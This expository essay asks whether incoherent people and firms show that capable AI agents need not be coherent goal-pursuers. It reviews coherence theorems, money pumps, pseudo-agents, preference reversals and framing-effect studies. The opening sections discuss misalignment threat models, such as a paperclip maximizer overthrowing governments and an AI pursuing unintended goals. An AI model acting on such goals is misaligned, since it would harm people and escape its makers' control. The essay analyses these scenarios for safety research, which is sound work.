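# Incoherent humans and organizations as a reference class for capable AI agents

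## The argument from people and firms, and the terms it uses

A reference class is a set of known cases used to judge what to expect of a new one. For advanced AI agents, meaning systems that act over many steps to reach a goal, the nearest known cases are people and organizations. Neither is consistent. People reverse their preferences when the same question is worded differently, and firms pursue strategies that conflict. Yet both achieve very large goals, such as building cities, eradicating diseases and running supply chains across oceans. Some writers infer that AI agents could likewise be very capable without being coherent. Others reply that people and firms are coherent in the ways that matter, or that they are the wrong comparison.

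In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People and firms are the most capable agents known.
2. People and firms are incoherent.
3. So an agent can be very capable without being coherent.
4. So very capable AI agents need not be coherent.

Capability here means the range and difficulty of the goals an agent can reach. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a counterexample to the opening premise, because it can only play chess.

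The argument is against the expectation that a very capable AI will consistently pursue one goal. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) gives the standard illustration. The owner of a paperclip company tells a superintelligent system to maximize production, and the system works out that the plan yielding the most paperclips includes overthrowing governments and paving the Earth with factories. To carry out this plan, the system would need both intelligence and an unwavering hold on its one goal. Sohl-Dickstein calls the second requirement "supercoherence", meaning behavior much more coherent than that of any person or human institution. He observes that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly sabotage themselves. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same assumption in scenarios of misalignment, where an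 AI pursues a goal its makers did not intend. AIs in these scenarios must "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon", and Hägele, Gema and colleagues doubt that training will reliably produce AIs that do.

The conclusion is worded modestly, with "need not", so one agent that is both capable and incoherent is enough to prove it. Several writers make stronger claims. Sohl-Dickstein conjectures that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, an idea he tried out in a small survey of fellow scientists. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous forum writer DragonGod (2023) suspects, with self-described "low confidence", that strict coherence may be unnatural for any general intelligence, and asks its defenders to explain why no animal or person has it. One commenter replied that evolution produced a species just able to build computers, and that this species will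 now build the coherent agent because building one is a shorter route than evolving into one. Another pointed out that people whose values shift can still build a machine with a fixed goal. If either commenter is right, human incoherence is poor evidence about the machines that humans go on to build, though it is still good evidence about what is possible.

### Three meanings of "coherence"

Much of the dispute comes from a single word doing several jobs.

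Consistency of choice, in the psychologists' sense, means choosing as if by one stable ranking of the options, however someone describes them or asks about them. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), collect the rules researchers have used to judge it. One is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Another requires people to give the same answer when the same outcome is described in two ways.

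The paperclip story depends on an agent pursuing a single fixed goal. DragonGod's "strong coherence" is a strict version of this, in which the agent always picks the action that best serves one unchanging measure of value.

In the remaining sense, an agent is coherent if its parts do not work against one another. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel, so that they cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. It also describes a company that cycles through three chief executives and tries one week to expand into textiles and the next to cut everything outside its central business. This kind of conflict can be hidden from an observer. Two couples may both be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the afternoon and the other unable to agree on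 whether to drive to the mountains or the sea.

An agent can have any of these without the others. A couple who run a café, treated as one agent, can show this. In the first case, both always want only to keep the café open. She raises prices to cover the rent, but he hands out discount cards to fill the tables, and the discounts cancel the increase. They also buy coffee beans under a "ten percent off" sign, having turned down the same beans last week at the same final price without the sign. The pair has a single fixed goal, but its parts conflict and its choices are inconsistent. In the second case, they agree on prices but still buy because of the sign, and they want to keep the café one year and move to the coast the next. Their parts no longer conflict, but their goal changes and their choices are still inconsistent. In the third case, they write down what money, free evenings and good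 coffee are each worth to them, and use that list to answer every supplier, regardless of the sign. They now choose consistently among several goals, but his discounts may still cancel her price increases.

The distinction matters because the evidence for premise 2 can concern one sense of coherence while the conclusion concerns another. A woman who answers a lottery question differently when the wording changes may still spend forty years trying to reach the Senate. Her answers show that she lacks consistency of choice, but not whether a capable AI could pursue one goal for a long time, which is what the worried writers fear. Sohl-Dickstein's survey question combined these senses by asking raters to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior, how self-consistent its goals are, and how far it undermines itself.

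Hägele and colleagues instead measure how consistently a model fails. They run it many times on the same task and split its error into bias (the error that stays the same from run to run) and variance (the part that changes), so that error equals bias squared plus variance. "Error incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. A value of 0 means that the model always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means that its failures have no pattern. The measure depends only on mistakes, and *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition, as is a broken model that gives one answer to every question. This is fair as an objection to the word "coherent", since a low score cannot show that a system has a goal.

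### Expected utility and the money pump

The textbook standard for consistency of choice is expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. To value an uncertain option X, the agent multiplies the utility u of each outcome o by its probability p under that option, and adds up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

A coherent agent in this sense always takes the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of someone who values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. A stranger offers to take one apple and toss a coin, giving one orange for heads and three plums for tails. Heads is worth 2 apples and tails 1.5, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, and the agent should accept it. The formula does not specify what an agent should value.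 A utility function can weigh oranges, friendship and sleep together, so a perfect maximizer need not have a narrow goal like making paperclips.

The usual argument for choosing consistently is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to an inconsistent agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, since A has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is now large. The candidate therefore accepts the dean's offer to exchange A for C for $20, then pays another $20 to exchange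 C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would pay to exchange A for C again.

A candidate who foresees the whole series of swaps can avoid the loss. Knowing that the last swap leads back to A with less money, the candidate stops at C, which the candidate prefers to A. Gustafsson therefore reverses the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave contract A in place and end the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses again, C. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A for free. The candidate reasons backward. At the last offer, the candidate would choose C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would choose B. The first offer is then a choice between A less $20 and B, and the candidate, who prefers A to B by more than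 $20, pays. Foresight doesn't prevent the loss here, because the candidate's own preferences rule out refusing every offer.

### What coherence theorems claim

Coherence theorems, as writers on AI use the term, generalize from such cases. According to Yudkowsky, if an agent never defeats itself in some specified way, an observer can describe it as having a matching kind of consistency. An agent with all these kinds of consistency looks like a maximizer of expected utility. He adds in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

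This leads to the prediction that sufficiently advanced AI will look like an expected utility maximizer. The reasoning is that an agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none, and that sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such strategies. If this reasoning were sound, the example of people and firms would be weak evidence about advanced AI, because their incoherence would be a defect that more capable agents lose.

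The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the opening claim. Under the best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, including transitivity and completeness. The theorem doesn't address losing money. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes transitivity and completeness.

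Thornley challenges the completeness axiom, which requires an agent, for any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Somebody choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may do neither. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make the choice easier, as it would if the person were indifferent. An agent with such a gap in its preferences could in principle trade the egg plus a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backward through them, and has transitive strict preferences (if it strictly prefers A to B and B to C, it also strictly prefers A to C).

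A commenter on the essay gave a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps cannot have cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that ruling out cycles is far from enough to establish expected utility maximization. Both points seem right. A determined trader can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, but an agent can be safe from exploitation and still not maximize expected utility. This supports step 3 of the argument without appealing to human beings. Harris summarizes a paper in which Adam Bales makes a broader attack. Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximizing expected utility, and that anyone could predict the behavior of an agent that maximized it.

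### Pseudo-agents

Capable systems may push toward particular outcomes without maximizing a utility function. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls such machines pseudo-agents. Full maximization takes more computation than any physical thing can perform, so everything that pursues goals, including people, is a pseudo-agent.

She describes a range of systems that starts with a thermostat, then one with a better algorithm, then one that also works the windows. A system far along the range takes every worthwhile chance to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She thinks humans may not be very far along, but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. This weakens any reassurance drawn from human incoherence, because an AI exactly as incoherent as a person could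 still do what ambitious people do.

Grace places more hope in "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely but are even less like maximizers than people are. Her example is a robot that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would not look for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent. She suggests that buyers might well prefer such machines if full maximizers tend to do damage their owners did not foresee.

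Would an incoherent agent at least repair itself once it noticed the waste? In her 2021 essay Grace argues that the incentive is real. It can work through the agent's own reforms, through the people or processes that shape it, or through competition with more coherent rivals. But nobody knows how strong it is, and hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. (She warns against leaning on this, since computers have quickly done things that took evolution ages.)

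An agent that tries to fix an inconsistency in its preferences can also remain incoherent. Grace's later essay describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it corrects this by valuing the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than real improvements.

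### Questions to put to each case

Three questions make the cases comparable: which coherence is missing, what its absence costs, and what makes up for it.

Asking which coherence is missing guards against the slide from an inconsistent answer on a questionnaire to the lack of a lasting goal.

In theory, a person with intransitive preferences can be used as a money pump, led through a series of trades that each seem worthwhile but together lose them money. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature on money pumps and intransitive choice and found 107 articles, but no demonstration of a person whom others continually exploited in this way. This suggests but does not prove that incoherence loses people little money, since a pump also needs someone who knows the victim's preferences and bothers to exploit them. Arkes and colleagues also show that coherent beliefs can be false and harmful.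 A person who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 percent sure that it does, has coherent beliefs. By one estimate they cite, some 330,000 people died because a South African government that held a similar view failed to provide timely treatment.

Even if incoherence makes an agent less effective, a capable enough agent may still get a lot done. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an agent with 100 units of capability that applies 90 percent of them coherently has an effective capability of 90, while one with 300 units that applies only half has 150. The less coherent agent gets more done, and it is also more dangerous if its goals are bad.

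An agent may compensate for its own incoherence, as with Thornley's policy of never accepting an option worse than one it has already refused, or its surroundings may compensate for it. The second case complicates the comparison with AI. If a man's inconsistency does him little harm because his wife checks the bills and the bank declines the loan, his record is evidence about people with similar safeguards, and an AI agent would need something in their place.

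## Preference reversals among students and casino gamblers

A preference reversal happens when a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to bring this about. Each pair sets a likely small win against an unlikely large one. One of their pairs, with the stakes in dollars, is:

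- P bet (for probability): a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- $ bet: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The expected value of a bet is its average result over a very long run of plays. Here the two differ by little more than a cent:

EV(P) = (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) = $3.86

EV($) = (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $3.85

A person can reasonably choose either bet. Someone who dislikes risk will take the P bet, and someone who wants a chance to win $16 will take the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects first saw the two bets side by side and picked the one they would rather play. They then saw each bet alone and priced it, usually by giving the lowest amount for which they would sell the right to play it. Anyone with a single stable ranking should put the higher price on the bet they picked, so putting it on the other bet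 is inconsistent.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between paired imaginary bets and, after about an hour of other work, priced each bet. They picked the P bet about half the time, and in 83 percent of those cases they then asked more for the $ bet. For 127 of the students, this happened with every pair in which they had picked the P bet. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because the students had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they picked, from "slight" to "very strong", and the preferences they later reversed were on average as strong as the ones they kept.

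In the second experiment, 66 students stated the highest price they would pay to play each bet. People tend to offer less as buyers than they ask as sellers, so Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the effect might shrink, and it did.

In the third experiment, they took great care to rule out confusion and boredom. Fourteen male undergraduates, each tested alone, made each choice three times and priced each bet three times. Before the final round of each task, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. The students then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel, which also produced a counteroffer for each bet. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the counteroffer. Otherwise the student played the bet. Students therefore did best by stating what they thought each bet was worth, because their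 price determined only whether they sold the bet, not how much they received for it. For example, a student who thought a bet was worth $4 but asked $6 would miss the chance to sell it for $5.

The proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report give these rates:

| Experiment | Stakes | Price | P bet picked, $ bet priced higher | $ bet picked, P bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (173 students) | Imaginary | Selling | 83% | 6% |
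| 2 (66 students) | Imaginary | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 3 (14 students) | Real | Selling | 56% | 11% |

Random mistakes would also produce some reversals. To test whether they could produce all of them, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and sometimes gives the wrong answer when choosing or when pricing. The observed proportions determine p × (1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25, but the values from the three experiments were 0.27 or more, so no probability fits. The closest is p = 0.5, at which the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, 42.5 percent of all responses were reversals in favor of the $ bet and 3.1 percent were the other way.

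Students judging imaginary bets may not care much about their answers, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino with patrons who played for real money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1973). The gamblers reversed their preferences as the students had, both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that gain it.

Economists had reason to resist the finding, since much of their theory assumes that choices and prices express the same preferences. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit it as a problem for economics and failed. The effect survived their changes of method (Collins and James, 2015), and they even found it stronger when students had money at stake. This last result is less certain because it depends on how one counts reversals, and Arkes and colleagues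 cite several studies in which real rewards made reversals less frequent, though real money alone has not eliminated them.

### Why prices and choices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to people pricing a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward. The P bet's $4 prize is already close to its expected value, but for the $ bet people have to come down from $16 to about $4, and they usually stop too soon. In the first experiment, asking prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for the P bets averaged 7 cents below it. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, because they can compare odds with odds and losses with losses.

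The second experiment, which used 49 different pairs, supports this account. When the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, students picked the P bet 73 percent of the time. When the P bet carried the larger loss, they picked it only 34 percent of the time. The size of the losses had no such effect on their prices. The larger the $ bet's prize relative to the P bet's, the more students priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). One student in the third experiment defended his price for a $ bet by saying it was less than half of the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he answered that he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points when pricing.

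Another possible explanation is that people's preferences are circular. Suppose a woman picks the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by offering her a choice between $4 in cash and each bet. If she takes the $ bet over the cash, and the cash over the P bet, her choices are circular, since she also takes the P bet over the $ bet. If she takes the cash over both bets, her choices are consistent with one another and her $5 price for the $ bet was too high.

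Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, conclude that the main cause is that people overprice bets with a low probability and a high payoff, and that circular preferences cannot adequately explain the effect. They attribute the overpricing to "scale compatibility", meaning that a payoff in dollars weighs more heavily when people must also answer in dollars.

The reversal is a narrower kind of incoherence than it first seems. Most people who reverse judge bets in two ways that give different answers, but they don't have a circular ranking of the bets. A trader who offered them only direct swaps could not exploit them. To profit, the trader would have to get them to name prices and then hold them to those prices.

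### Money pumps with real subjects

To run the money pump, the trader first sells the woman the $ bet for $5, her stated price. The trader then offers to swap it for the P bet, and she accepts because she prefers the P bet. Finally, the trader buys the P bet from her for $3, again her stated price. She is back to holding no bets but has $2 less, and the trader can sell her the $ bet again.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students in their third experiment who had made reversals and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the experimenter explained this pump, and two refused to change anything, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. Alternatively, these two may have refused because they didn't expect to meet such a trader.

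The trader may also have trouble with the opening sale. Most of the prices in these experiments are selling prices, but the victim has to *buy* the $ bet. The buyers in the second experiment offered an average of 4 cents below expected value for the $ bets, and the sellers in the first asked an average of 7 cents below expected value for the P bets. A trader who sold $ bets and bought P bets at these averages would make about 3 cents a round. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different students and different bets, but it suggests that a pump would often earn much less than the $2 in the example.

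Few researchers have run one for money. Arkes and colleagues searched for studies of preference reversals and of the rule they break, that the method of asking should not change the preference. Of 1,036 articles, they found four that tested whether people who reversed then lost something by it. All four used arbitrage, meaning that the experimenter exploited the gap between a subject's choices and prices. According to Arkes and colleagues, the results were:

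- Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985) found that arbitrage cut the average cost of each reversal by 39 percent. It did not make reversals less frequent, though they were already infrequent.
- Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, counted 39 reversals before arbitrage and 5 after at most two transactions. In a group with no limit on transactions, the count fell from 55 to 1 after three.
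- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) began with a reversal rate of 33 percent, which halved after three rounds of arbitrage and fell below 5 percent after the ninth.
- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that after three rounds only 2 of 54 participants still reversed.

Three of the four studies found that reversals quickly almost disappeared. But in the 1985 study, subjects kept reversing as often as before and lost less each time, as they would if they had moved their two prices closer together without putting them in the right order.

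Experiments without arbitrage give mixed evidence on whether reversals fade with practice. James Cox and David Grether (1996) had subjects price the bets in a sealed-bid auction with immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth the bids generally agreed with the subjects' choices. The results after five rounds were different when subjects instead repeated a pricing task alone, against a random counteroffer. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2010) used real money over six rounds and saw no decline. In another market experiment, by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), the usual reversal disappeared, but the opposite one, choosing the $ bet while putting a higher price on the P bet, became more common. Braga and colleagues attribute this to a feature of their procedure, but it still shows that experience can change people's prices without making them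 consistent.

Describing the bets differently can also reduce reversals. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, described each bet as one that the subject would play 1, 10 or 100 times. Subjects reversed as usual for a single play, but much less when the bet would be played many times. The bets were hypothetical, so the subjects had no losses to learn from. The prospect of repeated play probably turned their attention to the average result, which is nearly the same for both bets.

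### Does incoherence cost anything?

Arkes and colleagues use the four arbitrage studies as part of a larger argument that incoherence seldom harms people, or that where it does, they learn to avoid it. They also looked for harm from other kinds of inconsistency, such as letting an irrelevant third option change the preference between two others. None of the 200 publications they found on this effect showed actual harm. They then asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. The researchers proposed ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought one new study among them was worth a closer look. Its subjects had placed bets that broke a rule of probability, but the bets were hypothetical.

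Some apparent incoherence comes from following a sensible rule. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The guest is consistently following the rule of not taking the last apple. He fails the formal test of coherence because adding an apple reverses his preference between an apple and nothing, and he would have to give up his manners to pass it.

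They also cite a study of more than 800 people by Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011). In it, people whose preferences were inconsistent over time and who violated expected utility theory earned *more* on average than those who were consistent, after controlling for household income and attitudes to risk.

Another of their examples is weaker. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) questioned 125 academics, nearly all economists, about the PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer. The study measured whether each person's probability estimates were consistent with each other and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between the two was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Berg and colleagues found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to losses, but they also found that the men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they had taken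 it. If beliefs had little influence on that decision, inconsistent beliefs had little chance to do harm, and the study cannot show how much harm they do when decisions depend on beliefs.

The arbitrage studies fit poorly with the claim that incoherence is harmless. Subjects who reversed their preferences could lose money until they changed their answers, and the usual explanation is that they changed them to stop the losses. This is evidence that exploitation removes reversals, as someone who expects capable agents to become coherent would predict. It is also evidence that reversals lose people money wherever a trader is ready to exploit them. The claim by Arkes and colleagues survives only because it has two parts, one that holds if nobody finds any harm and another that holds if somebody finds harm that later fades.

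The second half requires people to notice their losses. This is easy in the laboratory, where the same trader takes their money on the same bets several times within minutes. Outside it, a loss of this kind may go unnoticed for years. A man might ask $7 for the $ bet and be willing to sell the P bet for $4. If he turns down $6 for the $ bet and plays it, he has made a mistake by his own answers, since he prefers the P bet to the $ bet and $6 to the P bet. On average the refusal costs him $2.15. But if he wins the $16, he will think he was right to refuse, and if he loses, he will probably blame his luck. No trader has taken money from him, and he can't tell from the result that his price was too high.

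Arkes and colleagues concede much of this. They say that without arbitrage the cost of a reversal "is not apparent", and that finding no evidence of a cost does not prove that there is none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have looked for them, found nothing and not published. A reviewer of their article objected that financial analysts continually search for inconsistencies to exploit. Arkes and colleagues replied that a market can behave irrationally without anyone in it being incoherent. For instance, stock returns vary with the weather, which may cost investors money but breaks no rule of consistency. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the analysts find no incoherence to exploit.

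The searches therefore support only the claim that few people have measured the losses from incoherence, not that such losses are rare. The arbitrage experiments are stronger evidence, and they favor the view that pressure removes incoherence, at least when people can see the same loss recurring. There is little reason to expect the same correction when losses are scattered or easy to mistake for bad luck. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1971 that a person who prices bets by a rough shortcut saves effort and may do nearly as well as someone who calculates, assuming that the world, unlike their experiments, "is not designed to take advantage" of the shortcut. How much an agent loses through its reversals depends on how often that assumption is false.

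## Framing effects among doctors and high test scorers

The students and gamblers who reversed their preferences had no special skill at judging bets. They contradicted themselves across two different questions, one about choosing and one about price. In a framing effect, people choose differently on the same question when the same outcomes are described in different words. Researchers have found framing effects in highly trained people, including physicians choosing a treatment for cancer.

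The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They told students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

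| Wording | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that no one will: chosen by 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will: chosen by 78% |

The two rows offer the same choice. If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 means 400 die. The gamble also leads to 400 deaths on average, since (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400. A student can reasonably prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble, but should prefer the same one in both rows.

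Each student read only one wording, so the inconsistency appears only when the groups are compared. If the groups were alike, at least 50 percent of the students (72 minus 22) would have chosen the sure program under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risks. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. The word "saved" makes 600 deaths the starting point, so people see the programs' outcomes as gains, whereas "die" makes zero deaths the starting point, so they see the same outcomes as losses. Suppose the felt value of a number of lives is its square root, with a minus sign for losses. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is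 worth only 8.2, so the sure program looks better. But 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples, 25 of them in the United States. The effect size was 0.60 standard deviations (99 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original. If the two groups were about equal in size, this means a gap of at most 29 percentage points between the wordings, compared with 50 in the original. The gap was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and it hardly depended on the country or on whether people took part in a laboratory or online.

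Taking the question seriously doesn't seem to be enough to remove the framing effect, judging by studies run during the COVID pandemic. In the autumn of 2020, the political scientist Brian Gaines gave 1,000 Americans a version about loosening COVID restrictions and found a gap of only about 5 points, which could easily be chance (*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, 2025). His "saved" wording included the phrase "200 of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 easier to notice. Most of the 11 other estimates he compared with his own, all from the same year, were at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues found. Among his own respondents, those who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a larger gap, of about 20 points, though there were too few of them to be sure.

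### Doctors choosing a cancer treatment

Tversky and Kahneman mention that university faculty and physicians switched their choices with the framing, as the students did. Gaines also retells Kahneman's story of Tversky giving the problem to public-health officials, who switched too and responded with "embarrassed silence" when told they had been inconsistent.

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) ran the fullest test of medical expertise in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*. They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Everyone received a summary of both treatments' results, but the summaries varied in three ways. They gave the probability of either living or dying, they either named the treatments or did not, and they reported either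 cumulative probabilities (the chance of being alive or dead by a certain time) or life expectancy.

McNeil and colleagues report that in every group, surgery was substantially more attractive relative to radiation when the summary named the treatments, when it gave life expectancy, and when it gave the chances of living instead of dying. Only the last effect is clearly a failure of consistency, because every physician knows that a 90 percent chance of living is a 10 percent chance of dying. By contrast, a physician who learns that one treatment is surgery can draw on everything else she knows about surgery, and life expectancy is a different statistic from the chance of surviving a given period.

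So the wording affected the physicians' choices despite their medical training. They presumably knew how to convert one figure into the other, but someone who already has a usable figure has no obvious reason to convert it. The experiment is less informative about how well physicians practice medicine, because they were choosing for themselves, in an imagined illness, from a short summary, with no scans to examine and no colleague to consult.

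### Test scores and seeing both wordings

General intelligence, like expertise, doesn't seem to prevent framing effects. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases, including framing effects, had no correlation with cognitive ability.

This result depends on the study design. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, which summarizes the research, says that framing effects are "quite independent of intelligence if run in between-subjects designs", where each person sees only one wording. To avoid the effect, someone who sees only "200 people will be saved" would have to restate the question in terms of deaths without being prompted, and a high test score doesn't seem to make people do that. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both wordings, so intelligence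 can help them notice that the two match and give the same answer to both.

Stanovich and West also found that ability does help people avoid certain other errors. One is denominator neglect, or judging a lottery by its number of winning tickets while ignoring the total number of tickets. Both numbers are in the problem, so a careful reader can catch the mistake.

A different experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows how much visibility matters. They gave 150 students two decisions on the same page and told them to look at both before answering:

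- Choose between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000.
- Choose between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000.

Of the students, 73 percent chose A and D, which together give a 25 percent chance to win $240 and a 75 percent chance to lose $760. Only 3 percent chose B and C, which give a 25 percent chance to win $250 and a 75 percent chance to lose $750, and so are $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 students the two bets with the amounts already combined, all 86 chose the better one.

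The students in the first group had all the figures and only a little arithmetic to do, but they still chose a dominated strategy. According to coherence arguments, a capable agent will avoid this kind of mistake. A similar group did much the same when real money was at stake. Both decisions were on the page, but people became consistent only when someone else had put the options in a form that exposed the conflict.

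Some evidence suggests that greater ability makes framing effects stronger. In *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) tested 86 people and found a pronounced framing effect among those with a high working memory capacity (the amount someone can hold in mind at once) but none among those with a low one. They suggest that people with a higher capacity process the details of the wording more fully. The result is weak because the sample was so small, and the seven studies by Stanovich and West are better evidence that ability makes little difference.

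If the seven studies used university students, as much of this group's research does, they were less likely to find a correlation, because students vary less in ability than the general population. Comparisons among people also can't settle how a far more capable agent would behave, since it might routinely check every question for equivalent wordings. The findings do count against the idea that intelligence automatically brings consistency. Within the range studied, consistency also seems to require a visible conflict. This matters for tests of language models too, because presenting each wording in a separate conversation hides the conflict from the model.

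### What a choice of words tells the listener

All this assumes that the two wordings tell people the same thing, which Sher and McKenzie (2006) dispute in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Two statements can be logically equivalent, meaning that one is true exactly when the other is, and still differ in what a listener can learn from them. They are "information equivalent" only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. If speakers tend to choose different wordings in different circumstances, a listener who responds differently to the two is reasoning well.

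Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which people rolled a weighted die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of those whose die had one black side reported how often black had come up, but only 36 percent of those whose die had five black sides did. People tend to mention whatever was more frequent than they expected. A listener who thinks the two dice equally likely and hears "black, three out of six" can therefore infer that the probability that the die had only one black side is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 percent.

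Listeners pick up on such cues. In one experiment, people were given a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked to pour water from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full than those asked for a half-full cup. Questionnaires afterward showed that participants didn't know what the experiment was about.

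The same applies to medicine. Speakers are more likely to describe a treatment by its mortality rate when that rate is higher than usual, and listeners infer from this wording that it is. A patient who doesn't know the usual rate can therefore reasonably worry more on hearing "20 percent mortality" than on hearing "80 percent survival".

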